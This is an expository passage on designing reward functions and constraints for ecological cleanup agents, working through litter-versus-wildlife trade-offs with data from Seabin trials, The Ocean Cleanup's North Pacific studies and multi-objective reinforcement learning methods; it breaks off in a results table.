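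The directive's lower threshold is more relevant to daily work, but it can miss gradual loss. Suppose the area of a seagrass bed normally varies by two hectares from year to year, and the vessel reduces it by one hectare a year. No single year's loss stands out from the natural variation, yet after ten years the bed is ten hectares smaller than it would have been. A designer who uses the legal threshold should apply it to the total loss since the vessel started work.

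## Weighing litter removed against life lost

A vessel can stay far below every legal threshold for damage and still kill animals every day it works. Somebody has to decide whether the litter it collects is worth those deaths. People who clean up contaminated land face a similar choice, since digging poisoned mud out of a marsh also destroys its plants. They use net environmental benefit analysis, which compares the benefits and damage of a cleanup with the effects of leaving the pollution in place.

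Efroymson, Nicolette and Suter (2004), in *A framework for net environmental benefit analysis*, define the net benefit as the gain in the value of environmental services or other ecological properties, minus the value of the adverse effects that the cleanup itself causes. For an option a, this is

N(a) = G(a) − D(a)

where G is the gain and D is the damage. Leaving the contamination in place is normally one of the options. It brings no gain and does no new damage, so it scores zero, and any option with a negative score is worse than doing nothing. The analyst calculates N for every option and ranks them.

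A reward function that adds points for litter removed and subtracts points for deaths has the same form, but it needs more precise numbers. An analyst comparing three plans only needs to know which is best, whereas an agent makes thousands of small choices that each depend on exactly how much litter removed makes up for one death. A useful check on that exchange rate is the break-even weight, the penalty per death at which the points for litter and deaths cancel out.

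### A litter trap in a Plymouth marina

The Seabin is a stationary device that catches floating litter in sheltered water. It is barely an agent, since the only decision is whether to run it, but that makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Parker-Jurd, Smith and colleagues tested one in a marina in south-west England (*Evaluating the performance of the 'Seabin'*, 2022). It caught an average of 58 pieces of litter a day, mostly plastic pellets, polystyrene balls and plastic fragments. It also caught one marine organism for every 3.6 pieces of litter, and half of these were dead when the researchers retrieved them.

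Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per piece of litter and subtracts w points per death. If half of the organisms die, there is one death for every 7.2 pieces, so the device earns 7.2 − w points per death. If w is above 7.2, the total is negative and the best policy is to switch off.

The published counts don't divide exactly. At one organism per 3.6 pieces, 58 pieces would come with 16 organisms a day, but Parker-Jurd and colleagues report about 13. The University of Plymouth, announcing the results, put the share of dead organisms at around 60% instead of half. The break-even penalty depends on which figures the designer uses:

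| | One organism per 3.6 pieces | 13 organisms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Half dead | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| 60% dead | 6.0 | 7.4 |

Under all four estimates, the device keeps running with a penalty of 5 and switches off with a penalty of 10. With a penalty of 7, the decision depends on how a discrepancy in the data is resolved. All four estimates count every organism found dead in the Seabin as killed by it. According to the university, some died after entering, but others may have drifted in dead. If the device killed only half of them, the break-even penalties would double.

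The unit of litter matters even more. The Seabin collected 1,828 pieces in 750 hours, weighing 0.18 kilograms in total, or about 0.1 grams each. If the reward were 1 point per gram instead of 1 point per piece, the break-even penalty would fall from 7.2 to about 0.7, and a penalty of 5 per death would switch the device off. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether "5 points per death" is strict or lenient without knowing what earns a point.

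In the SafeLife experiments, an agent that stopped moving was a sign that the side-effect penalty was too high. For a Seabin, staying off may be the right choice. But a Seabin can be worth running at some hours even if it isn't worth running all day. Suppose it catches 40 pieces of litter and kills two animals while the tide is going out, and catches 18 pieces and kills six animals while the tide is coming in. Over the whole day, that is one death per 7.25 pieces, close to the Plymouth figure. With a penalty of 10 per death, running all day scores −22, but running only on the outgoing tide scores +20. A controller that could learn this pattern would do better than one that only compares running all day with never running.

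Hand nets collected litter much faster than the Seabin. The researchers cleaned the same marina five times with hand nets, from pontoons or boats, and collected an average of 19.3 grams per clean in up to five minutes. According to the university, the Seabin caught 0.0059 grams in a similar time. Dividing its total catch by its running time gives a higher figure, about 0.02 grams in five minutes, but the hand nets were still more than 900 times faster. Ten such cleans, less than an hour of work, would collect more than the Seabin did in 750 hours, provided there was enough litter within reach. A full analysis would need a count of the animals the hand nets caught. Still, even if a designer tunes the penalty so that the Seabin switches on at the right times, hand nets may be the better option.

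Parker-Jurd and colleagues concluded that the device had minimal benefit in that marina. They also worried that such devices could create false optimism and distract from changing how people make, use and dispose of plastic, effects that a count of litter and deaths would not include.

### Scoring nine groups of animals in the North Pacific

Researchers can count most of what a machine catches in a marina, but they can't observe much of the harm that plastic and its cleanup cause in the open ocean. Egger, Booth and colleagues (2025) therefore used expert scores in *Evaluating the environmental impact of cleaning the North Pacific Garbage Patch*, their net environmental benefit analysis of System 03, the towed barrier that The Ocean Cleanup operates. They considered harm from macroplastic (pieces larger than 5 millimetres), microplastic (smaller pieces, down to a thousandth of a millimetre),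 and the cleanup itself.

For each of nine groups of organisms, they scored each source of harm from 1 to 3 on five measures: how far the impact extends, how long it lasts, how badly it affects health, how hard it is to reverse, and how often it occurs. The vulnerability score is the geometric mean of the five:

V = (extent × duration × intensity × reversibility × frequency)^(1/5)

Sea turtles, for example, scored 2, 3, 3, 2 and 3 for macroplastic. The product is 108, and its fifth root is 2.55. For cleanup, they scored 1, 2, 3, 2 and 3, which gives 2.05.

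| Group | Macroplastic | Microplastic | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooplankton | 1.64 | 2.55 | 1.43 |
| Neuston | 1.64 | 2.22 | 1.89 |
| Bony fish | 1.89 | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| Sharks and rays | 2.35 | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| Sea turtles | 2.55 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Seabirds | 2.77 | 2.22 | 1.15 |
| Marine mammals | 2.35 | 2.22 | 1.15 |
| Octopuses and squid | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.78 |
| Species living on the plastic | 1.00 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
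| Average | 1.91 | 2.31 | 1.75 |

The paper's abstract swaps the two averages, giving 2.3 for macroplastic and 1.9 for microplastic. The nine scores that Egger and colleagues list in their supplement show that the results section has them the right way round, because they average 1.91 for macroplastic and 2.31 for microplastic. Plymouth Marine Laboratory's *The Great Pacific Cleanup* (2025), a summary from a co-author's institute, also has them in the right order.

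The mistake matters because System 03 removes macroplastic and is not designed to catch microplastic. With the averages swapped, macroplastic looks clearly worse than cleanup, at 2.3 against 1.8. With the correct averages, the scores are 1.9 and 1.8, and the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.626). Only microplastic scored significantly higher than cleanup (p = 0.002). Cleanup scored worse than macroplastic for neuston, bony fish, octopuses and squid, and the species living on the plastic.

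Even the small difference in the averages depends on how long the cleanup lasts. Macroplastic scored 3 for duration in the seven groups with separate scores, while cleanup scored 2 in all nine because it is planned to finish in five to ten years. If plastic kept arriving and the fleet had to work longer than ten years, cleanup's duration score would rise to 3 and its average to 1.90, practically the same as macroplastic's. Egger and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "cleaning in perpetuity" and call for less plastic to enter the sea.

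The case for a net benefit therefore relies heavily on microplastic, since large pieces that stay in the water eventually break into small ones. But Egger and colleagues estimate that 74% to 96% of the increase in microplastic in the patch comes from outside it. In their model, microplastic increases by 6% a year without cleanup, and by 4.75% to 5.81% a year if the fleet removes 80% of the macroplastic. After 18 years at those rates, the patch would contain only about 3% to 19% less microplastic than without cleanup.

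The case for cleanup is stronger for animals that get entangled. The model predicts that, without cleanup, there would be between 86 and 140 kilograms of macroplastic per square kilometre in 2040. Removing 80% would leave 17 to 28 kilograms, which Egger and colleagues describe as within safe levels for sea turtles and marine mammals. However, the estimated safe level for turtles ranges from 2.1 to 37.8 kilograms, so the water would be safe for them only if the true value is in the upper part of that range. For seabirds, whose estimated safe level is below 1 kilogram, even a 90% cleanup would leave too much.

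The cleanup's carbon emissions are hard to compare with its carbon benefits. The fleet would emit about 2.9 million tonnes of carbon in total at its current performance, 1.0 million with better ships and a longer barrier, or 0.4 million if it could also find the densest plastic more efficiently. The floating plastic releases only 32 to 122 tonnes a year as it breaks down in sunlight. Egger and colleagues compare the fleet's emissions with a possible loss in the carbon that sinks from the surface of the patch. Microplastic interferes with how zooplankton feed, and after a century this could reduce the sinking carbon by 15 to 30 million tonnes a year. But that estimate covers all the microplastic, and the cleanup would prevent only a small part of the loss. Less sinking carbon also doesn't directly mean more carbon dioxide in the air. Egger and colleagues conclude that the overall climate effect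 is unknown.

The Ocean Cleanup's donors funded this study, and the organisation supplied the data on animals caught and employs seven of the 22 authors. One of the seven, Matthias Egger, proposed each score. The other authors then reviewed the scores, and the group revised them until everyone agreed. These ties do not make the scores wrong, and the supplement explains the reasons for each one, so a sceptic can change a score and recalculate the result. But because so much depends on expert judgement, it would be worth having a group without ties to the organisation repeat the scoring.

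### Why the scores cannot be reward weights

Egger and colleagues warn that a group with a score of 2 is more vulnerable than a group with a score of 1, but not necessarily twice as vulnerable. If a designer used the scores directly as reward weights, for example 2.05 for turtles and 1.15 for seabirds, the reward function would set how many seabirds are worth one turtle, which can't be determined from a ranking.

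Leaving out the fifth root doesn't change how the groups rank, because a larger product always has a larger root. But the average is then 51.6 for macroplastic and 23.8 for cleanup, so macroplastic looks more than twice as bad instead of 9% worse. The medians, which depend only on the order, are equal at 1.89. A reward function that used the scores as weights would be affected by the fifth root, which Egger and colleagues chose to keep the range manageable.

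The scores are also too coarse to guide an agent. Any mortality above 5% gets the top intensity score of 3. Egger and colleagues believe that 11 turtles died from being trapped in the system during 18 cleanup campaigns. They put mortality at 17% of all live turtles observed, including those that never entered the collecting bag. Among the 47 that entered it alive, 11 deaths would be 23%. The score would stay at 3 whether an agent raised that figure to 60% or lowered it to 6%, so the agent would have no reason to avoid the increase and would get no reward for the reduction.

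The lowest possible vulnerability score is 1. Octopuses shelter on floating plastic, and many small animals live on it, so Egger and colleagues think macroplastic is mostly good for both groups and gave each a 1. A reward function should give benefits the opposite sign from harms, but this scale has no negative scores.

Finally, each score describes an entire cleanup programme, so none of the five changes when an agent tows the barrier for another hour or turns away from a patch of jellyfish. The agent needs counts or rates to know how much harm one more hour does.

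The same supplement does contain counts for the 18 campaigns, in which System 03 and its predecessor collected 341,724 kilograms of waste and directly caught 25,771 animals, 84% of them bony fish. That is one animal for every 13.3 kilograms. If each kilogram earns 1 point, staying in port would score higher once the penalty exceeded 13.3 points per animal caught. If only turtle deaths counted, the break-even penalty would be about 31,000 points per turtle. The researchers also recorded at least 49,094 animals that lived on the plastic or had become entangled in it earlier, mostly crabs and barnacles. Including them lowers the break-even penalty to about 4.6 points per animal, though the crew can return some of the crabs to the sea.

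A reviewer can use these figures to see what a proposed weight implies. A designer who sets the penalty at 1,000 points per turtle is accepting one dead turtle for each tonne of plastic, about 30 times the death rate in those campaigns. The figures are not enough to set the right weights, because they don't establish how many animals a kilogram of plastic would have killed if it had stayed in the water.

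The scores are still useful for deciding which animals to watch. Based on their results, Egger and colleagues ask operators to pay particular attention to neuston, fish, sharks and turtles. Neuston are the hardest of these to count because most are smaller than the mesh, and plastic can crush those that stay in the bag before anyone sees them.

### A model of neuston and plastic

Most neuston can't swim away from a barrier. Spencer, Culhane and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the impact of new high seas activities on the environment*, used a simple population model to estimate what a permanent cleanup would do to them. If n is the density of one neuston species and p is the density of floating macroplastic, they change over time as

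dn/dt = a₁n + a₂n² − c₁kn

dp/dt = b₁ − b₂p − c₂kp

Here a₁ is the growth rate of a sparse neuston population, and a₂, which is negative, slows that growth as the animals become crowded. Plastic arrives at the rate b₁, and a fraction b₂ of it disappears naturally each year, mainly by breaking into small pieces. The cleanup effort is k, and each unit of it removes a fraction c₁ of the neuston and c₂ of the plastic. The original equations also include a direct effect of plastic on neuston growth, but Spencer and colleagues set it to zero because hardly any data exist.

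After a long time, both densities settle at levels where they no longer change. Setting dp/dt to zero gives p = b₁/(b₂ + c₂k). Without cleanup it would be b₁/b₂, so the fraction of plastic remaining is

p* = b₂/(b₂ + c₂k)

Rearranging gives the effort needed to reach any chosen p*:

k = (b₂/c₂)(1/p* − 1)

For the neuston, setting dn/dt to zero and dividing by the density without cleanup gives n* = 1 − c₁k/a₁. Substituting the expression for k produces the main result:

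n* = 1 − Π(1/p* − 1), where Π = (b₂/a₁)(c₁/c₂)

If the formula gives a negative number, n* is zero and the species is gone. The single number Π contains everything that matters for the neuston, and it is high when neuston grow slowly, when plastic disappears quickly by itself (so the fleet has to work harder to make a difference), or when the barrier catches neuston more efficiently than plastic.

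Neuston losses rise steeply as more plastic is removed. Removing half of the plastic makes 1/p* − 1 equal to 1, so the neuston lose a fraction Π. Removing 90% makes it equal to 9, so they lose nine times as much. If Π is 0.1, these losses are 10% and 90% of the neuston.

Spencer and colleagues did not say how much plastic a fleet should remove, but a weighted sum can extend their model to that question. Suppose that the fleet's objective is

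U = (1 − p*) + ρn*

where ρ is the weight on neuston relative to plastic. With ρ at 1, losing 10% of the neuston cancels out removing 10% of the plastic. Substituting for n* and setting the derivative with respect to p* to zero gives

−1 + ρΠ/p*² = 0, so p* = √(ρΠ)

The fraction of plastic remaining can't be more than 1, so if ρΠ is 1 or more, the best choice is no cleanup. With equal weights, the results are:

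| Π | Plastic to remove | Neuston remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 or more | none | 100% |

All three rows are possible for real neuston. Spencer and colleagues considered values of b₂ from 0.03 to 1.26 per year and of c₁/c₂ from 0.1 to 10. They used body size to estimate growth rates of 1.08 to 63.52 per year for small species and 0.08 to 4.75 for large ones. The extremes of these ranges put Π between about 0.00005 and 12 for small species and between about 0.0006 and 158 for large ones. At the geometric midpoints, Π is 0.023 for small species and 0.32 for large ones, so the best fleet for small species would remove 85% of the plastic and the best fleet for large species 44%. Both live in the same water, so a fleet can't choose a separate target for each.

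The formula p* = √(ρΠ) can also fail badly when the weight on neuston is low. If Π is 0.25 and ρ is 0.5, the formula gives a policy of removing 65% of the plastic, which leaves 54% of the neuston and scores 0.92. But at 80% removal the neuston are gone, so removing more plastic only raises the score, which reaches 0.95 at 95% removal. An agent that searched the whole range would find this higher score, which the formula misses. With equal weights, total removal never scores higher than the formula's answer. With a lower weight, a designer would need something other than a plain weighted sum, such as a minimum neuston population.

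### How much of the plastic a fleet should remove

The target in the North Pacific study's scenarios is to remove about 80% of the macroplastic, which makes n* equal to 1 − 4Π in the neuston model. With the midpoint values for large neuston, n* is below zero, so the species would disappear. But Egger and colleagues assume that only 1% to 3% of macroplastic breaks down each year, at or below the bottom of the range for b₂. With b₂ at 0.03 and the other values unchanged, Π falls to 0.049 and 81% of the large neuston survive. Spencer and colleagues mention a year-long laboratory experiment that also supports a low value. The disputed rate at which plastic breaks down can therefore determine whether the model predicts a modest loss or an extinction.

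The model also assumes that cleanup continues indefinitely over a closed area, while The Ocean Cleanup plans to stop after five to ten years and concentrate on about half of the patch. Neuston could drift in from elsewhere and repopulate the area. Spencer and colleagues expect a cleanup's effects to appear within months to decades, so a ten-year programme could end before slow-growing species reached their new population level.

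However, the model may be too optimistic in assuming that a population grows fastest when it is sparse. Blue sea dragons, which are small floating sea slugs, can't direct their movement and have to bump into one another to mate. Chong, Spencer and colleagues (2023) argue in *High concentrations of floating neustonic life* that such animals need places where they are very densely packed. If a barrier thinned them out, they might reproduce more slowly, and the population could collapse at a lower Π than the formula suggests.

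Choosing ρ is no easier than estimating Π. Spencer and colleagues found no concrete guidance in international law on weighing one environmental concern against another. The precautionary approach, which normally favours restraint when the evidence is uncertain, could justify stopping the cleanup to protect neuston or continuing it to protect turtles. These concerns also overlap, because loggerhead turtles and albatrosses in the North Pacific eat neuston, so a fleet that saves turtles from nets could also be removing their food.

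### The dispute over where neuston live

If neuston and plastic gather in the same places, a fleet that looks for plastic will also find neuston. Chong and colleagues tested whether they do by counting the animals and plastic in photographs of 22 net samples from a 2019 sailing expedition through the patch. The median density of neuston was about 34,400 per square kilometre in the central patch and 3,540 around its edge. Three of the five types of neuston were more common where there was more plastic. For the other two, which included the sea dragons, there were too few animals to tell.

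The Ocean Cleanup's *New research reveals no elevated densities of neuston within plastic hotspots* describes a much larger survey, with trawls at 278 locations. In the areas with the most plastic, about half of the patch, neuston were often as common as elsewhere in it or less common. The organisation calls this reassuring.

These findings are compatible because Chong and colleagues compared the middle of the patch with its surroundings, while The Ocean Cleanup compared the most polluted parts of the patch with the patch as a whole. Neuston can be ten times denser inside the patch than outside and still be no denser where the plastic is thickest than in the patch as a whole. The tenfold difference matters more for deciding whether to clean the patch at all, and the hotspot comparison matters more for deciding where in the patch to send the ships.

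Both surveys have weaknesses. Chong and colleagues had few samples, all from one summer, and three of the researchers also worked on the neuston model. The Ocean Cleanup has far more data but also a direct interest in the result. It acknowledges that it doesn't know why neuston are scarcer in some hotspots. If currents carry them elsewhere, hotspots are good places to collect plastic. If the plastic is harming them, the population is already depleted and cleanup could help it recover, a benefit that the neuston model leaves out.

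The hotspot result is useful for an agent that chooses its own route because it affects c₁/c₂, the only part of Π that people control. Egger and colleagues assume in their most efficient scenario that the fleet can find water with 2.1 times the average plastic density. If neuston are no denser there than elsewhere, each unit of effort collects 2.1 times as much plastic for the same number of neuston, and Π falls by the same factor. For large neuston at the midpoint values, Π drops from 0.32 to 0.15. With equal weights, the best fleet could then remove 61% of the plastic instead of 44%. A coarser mesh would also lower Π, but it would let more small fragments through.

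There are still few direct measurements of the barrier's effect on neuston. In 2023, The Ocean Cleanup collected ten pairs of samples by towing small nets in front of and behind System 03 at the same time. The nets in front caught 907 neuston in total and those behind caught 757, which is 17% fewer. But the count was lower behind the system in only five of the pairs, while it was higher in four and equal in one. Neuston density can vary enormously between two nets less than two kilometres apart. Egger and colleagues found no visible injuries on the animals behind the system, and they say they need more samples before drawing conclusions.

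Until better measurements exist, the previous section's argument for waiting applies to the size of the fleet. If 1% to 3% of the macroplastic breaks up each year, delaying the fleet's expansion by a year would let at most about 3% of it become fragments too small to recover, though turtles and seabirds would keep getting entangled in the rest. A fleet could start with the lower target of 44% and raise it if repeated trawls show that large neuston populations are not declining.

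## Choosing the form of the objective: weighted sums, limits and caution

In the neuston model, when the animals had a low weight, the weighted sum was highest once they were all gone. To rule that out, a designer can set a hard limit on harm, rank the values in strict order of priority, stop rewarding litter collection beyond a target, or give less reward for each extra kilogram collected. These forms can lead to different policies from the same measurements.

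### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a harbour authority can run its vessels in three ways. Sweeping the whole lagoon scores 10 for litter and 0 for habitat. Staying out scores 0 for litter and 10 for habitat. Working slowly along the edges scores 4 for each. With a weight of w on litter and 1 − w on habitat, the totals are 10w for sweeping, 10(1 − w) for staying out and 4 for working along the edges.

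Either 10w or 10(1 − w) is always at least 5, so no weights ever select edge work. Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the vessels from staying out to sweeping everything, with nothing in between. Yet edge work is Pareto optimal among the three, which means that neither alternative improves one score without lowering the other. Other rules do select it:

| Rule | Sweep (10, 0) | Edges (4, 4) | Stay out (0, 10) | Choice |
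|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | sweep |
| Most litter with habitat at 3 or more | not allowed | 4 | 0 | edges |
| Litter first, habitat to break ties | 10 | 4 | 0 | sweep |
| Each score counts up to 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | edges |
| Sum of square roots | 3.16 | 4 | 3.16 | edges |
| Smallest worst shortfall from (10, 10) | 10 | 6 | 10 | edges |

The last rule is Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scalarisation. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that a designer can reach every Pareto optimal policy by varying the rule's weights, which a weighted sum can't always do when policies are deterministic. In practice, training may still miss some of these policies. In the experiments in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), the Chebyshev rule found many, but not all, of the trade-offs that weighted sums missed, and both methods lost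 some solutions they had found earlier in training.

A good objection to the example is that if the authority tosses a coin between sweeping and staying out, the average is (5, 5), which beats edge work on both values. When policies can be random, any mixture of two achievable averages is also achievable, so the achievable averages form a convex set. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason why weighted sums are enough for many standard problems. But at w = 0.5, sweeping, staying out and every mixture of the two have a weighted sum of 5, so the weights don't determine which one training produces.

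Whether (5, 5) is a good result depends on how many lagoons there are. An authority with 40 similar lagoons could sweep 20, leave 20 alone, and get that average across them. With one lagoon, the coin leaves either a ruined bed or all of the litter. Suppose the authority judges a result by the worse of its two scores. The average result, (5, 5), is worth 5, but both results that can happen are worth 0, so edge work, which is worth 4, is better. The right calculation for a single lagoon is therefore the expected utility of what happens in a run, not the utility of the average. *Risk Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) trains agents on this expected utility.

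### A hard limit on harm

A limit suits a value for which somebody can defend a number, such as a minimum population or the harbour group's rule against causing serious suffering. The usual formulation is a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected total reward, as before. J_c(π) is the expected total of a separate cost, here the number of animals killed, and d is the limit. Most training methods turn the limit into a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ:

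L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The program improves the policy for the current λ, then updates the price:

λ ← max( 0, λ + α (J_c(π) − d) )

where α is a step size. The price rises while deaths exceed the limit and falls while they are below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation".

For example, a vessel might collect 60 kilograms per trip and kill two animals when it works slowly, and collect 100 kilograms and kill ten when it works fast. The limit is four deaths per trip. Going fast gains 40 kilograms for eight more deaths, so it earns more reward whenever λ is below 5. If λ starts at 4.5 and α is 0.5, the vessel goes fast and λ rises to 7.5. The vessel then goes slowly for three trips while λ falls to 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5, and the cycle begins again. Deaths average four per trip, but every fourth trip kills ten. The vessel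 deployed in the harbour will kill either two or ten animals per trip, depending on when training stops.

Real policies change more gradually, but the swings are a known problem. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute them to the multiplier lagging behind the policy, which makes training alternate between violations and excessive caution. The ordinary update responds only to accumulated violations. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) used a method from control engineering that also responds to the size of the present violation and how fast it is changing. According to Zhang and colleagues, this adds settings to tune and often does no better than the ordinary update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC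 Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports less oscillation with a controller that also compensates for disturbances, though only in simulation.

A limit on the expected total also allows harm to be concentrated in particular places and times. A fleet could meet it by killing nothing in open water and a great deal beside one nesting bank. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a network that gives each state its own multiplier, and add a squared penalty that takes effect before the multipliers have adjusted. In their experiments, this method did better than earlier ones on both safety and reward. If a nesting bank's boundaries are known, it is simpler to close the bank to the vessels.

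Two other weaknesses come from the formula itself. First, many versions discount future harm as well as future reward, so a vessel could stay within its limit by doing its damage late. A designer can avoid this by counting deaths without a discount. Second, the agent gains nothing by staying below the limit. If it is allowed four deaths, it will cause all four to collect one more bottle, unless the reward also includes a small penalty for each death.

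### Limits that move the damage

Where a limit applies matters as much as how strict it is. In deep-sea mining, for example, the Californian company Impossible Metals is developing robots that hover above the seabed and pick up nodules, lumps of metal-rich rock on which some animals live. Its chief executive told a US House subcommittee that the company planned to leave about 90% of nodules untouched (Gunasekara, 2026, *Testimony of Oliver Gunasekara*). In its own analysis, the company estimates that leaving 94% would be most profitable, and acknowledges that the robots would then collect from a larger area.

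The robots would pick the largest nodules, and by the company's figures the 6% they take would hold 20% of the mass. They would therefore have to cover about five times the area to collect the same tonnage as taking every nodule. If all nodules weighed the same, the area would be about 17 times as large (1/0.06).

Whether selective picking is better than stripping depends on what causes the harm. Taking 6% of the nodules from each of five square kilometres removes only 30% as many as stripping one, but the same mass. Suppose that removing every nodule from a square kilometre does 1 unit of harm, and that the noise, light and sediment from visiting it do v units. Stripping one square kilometre then does 1 + v. If harm depends on the number of nodules removed, selective picking does 0.3 + 5v, which is better only when v is below 0.175. If harm depends on their mass, because bigger nodules support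 more life, selective picking does 1 + 5v and is always worse. The company's figures don't show which applies.

A cleanup fleet with a limit of "no more than 5% of shoots cut in any hectare" could behave the same way, cutting 5% in one hectare and moving on to the next until it had thinned the whole bed. A second limit on the total cut across the lagoon would prevent this. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue for caps on the total resource use of whole economies, because gains in efficiency tend to lead to more production. If a vessel does half the damage per hour and the harbour responds by running it for three times as long, total damage to the seagrass rises by half.

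### Strict priorities

A lexicographic objective ranks values in strict order. The agent maximises its first reward and uses the second only to choose among policies that tie on the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as an example and presents training methods that provably converge.

A strict priority order among objectives is usually too rigid for cleanup. If avoiding deaths comes first, the vessel stays in port, because that kills no animals and no cleanup policy can do better. If collecting litter comes first, habitat almost never affects the choice, since two policies rarely collect exactly the same amount. An agent that puts turtles first would also choose a plan that collects 1 tonne with a 0.100% chance of killing a turtle over one that collects 100 tonnes with a 0.101% chance.

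Designers therefore add a threshold, so that the first value stops mattering once it is good enough. A sensible order for a harbour is to keep the chance of hitting a swimmer below one in a million, then keep expected animal deaths below four, then collect litter, but an agent with such an objective is harder to train. Most value-based methods rely on the Bellman equation, which treats the value of a plan as the reward now plus the value of what follows. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this addition no longer works with a threshold or another non-linear rule. If the vessel may kill four animals in a season, the right action in July depends on whether it has already killed none or three, so the state has to include the running count. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement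 Learning*, describe the few earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees, some of which failed to reach the goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm, tested on benchmark problems.

### Targets and diminishing returns

Some ecological goals, such as keeping starfish on a reef at ordinary numbers, have a natural stopping point. They suit a set-point, which penalises departures in either direction. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats such objectives as homeostasis, as when an animal eats until it is no longer hungry. The method adds the remaining gap to the state, so the agent can tell how far it is from the target. A set-point of 60 hectares would be wrong for seagrass, because the agent would lose reward if the bed grew further. A cap, min(hectares, 60), avoids that, but like a target baseline it gives the agent no incentive to protect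 any surplus.

O'Neill and colleagues recommend satisficing, or aiming for enough instead of the maximum, as a general remedy for the risks of optimisation. Satisficing removes the incentive to chase the last bottle into the reeds, but the form of the target matters. A pass-or-fail reward for reaching 60 hectares gives nothing for 59, so an agent that can't reach 60 has no reason to protect the 59. A capped reward avoids this problem because it increases with every hectare up to the target. An agent rewarded for being certain that it has met a target may also keep working long after it probably has, since each extra pass makes failure a little less likely.

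When no amount is clearly enough, the designer can use a concave utility, which makes each additional unit count for less. The square roots in the earlier table do this. They suit litter spread over several beaches, because the tenth bag from one beach earns less than the first from another. The designer has to apply the square root to the total collected. If it is applied at every step instead, the agent earns more by collecting slowly, since one piece in each of 100 steps earns 100, while 100 pieces in one step earn 10.

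The choice of curve also determines whether a change of units affects the agent's decisions. With square roots, measuring litter in grams instead of kilograms makes its term about 32 times larger, which gives litter much more weight. With logarithms, the change only adds a constant and alters no decision. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of losing the habitat completely, however small, outweighs every possible gain. That may be right for the last population of a species, but it would keep a vessel in port if its simulator assigned every trip a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the habitat.

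Concave objectives are harder to train because the program has to apply a curved function to averages estimated from noisy samples, which biases the result. For example, if the true average is 5 but the estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the square roots of the estimates average 1.58, below the correct value of 2.24. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects this bias by combining estimates from batches of different sizes. Halving the error then takes about four times as many samples, the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning and far fewer than earlier methods needed.

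### Average, worst case and the bad tail

All of these forms can use expected values, but an average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose a fast route scores 10 in nine years out of ten and −40 in the tenth, when migrating turtles cross it. A slow route scores 4 every year. The fast route has the higher average, 5 against 4. A worst-case objective compares only the lowest scores, −40 and 4, so the slow route ranks higher. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a tail-risk objective, averages the worst share of outcomes, say the worst quarter. For the fast route, that quarter consists of the 10% of years at −40 and another 15% at 10, which average −10, so the slow route also ranks higher under CVaR.

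CVaR and the worst-case objective lead to different choices when disasters are rare. If the turtles crossed once in a thousand years, the fast route would average 9.8 over its worst quarter of years. An agent using CVaR would then choose the fast route, while one using the worst-case objective would still choose the slow one.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives reasons for and against making agents risk-averse. Agents that maximise expected value tend to do better over many decisions, but most people are averse to risk, and an agent acting for them arguably should be too. For a fleet, the number of independent trials seems the best guide to how cautious to be, because outcomes average out over thousands of small decisions about which bottle to fetch, but not over a single decision to tow a barrier through the only spawning ground.

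Averages also require probabilities, which ecologists often lack. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviews real cases, including the Tallapoosa River in the United States, where managers spent nearly a decade adjusting a dam's flow for wildlife, recreation and power. Their formal model reduced the river to three states and four flow patterns, and the best balance is still controversial. In Delaware Bay, where migrating shorebirds declined after harvests of horseshoe crabs increased, the proposed plans considered just two competing population models.

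When nobody can say how likely each model is, a designer can optimise for the worst one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares this approach with a weighted average over models. In the neuston trade-off, with equal weights on plastic and large neuston, a worst-case planner that considered both breakdown rates would remove 44% of the plastic, and a planner that treated the two rates as equally likely would remove 57%. The weakness of the worst-case approach is that the plan depends entirely on the most pessimistic model. If somebody added a model in which any propeller noise empties the bay of fish, the planner would keep the fleet in port.

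### A planner trained on its worst quarter

In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) tested a tail-risk objective on the conservation planner CAPTAIN, using data on 583 marine species around New Zealand and a budget of 17,000 protected cells. CAPTAIN was originally trained with evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to the policy and follows those that raise the score of whole episodes. They replaced this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which assigns credit to each decision. They then replaced PPO's critic, the network that predicts future reward, with a distributional critic that predicts the whole range of possible rewards. For the tail-risk version, they trained only on the worst 25% of episodes.

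Each episode had a random pattern of disturbance. The table gives the model's projected number of species in each risk class at the end, and the last column totals those classed as Vulnerable or worse.

| Training | Cells per decision | Near Threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered | Hours | Vulnerable or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 | – | 102 |
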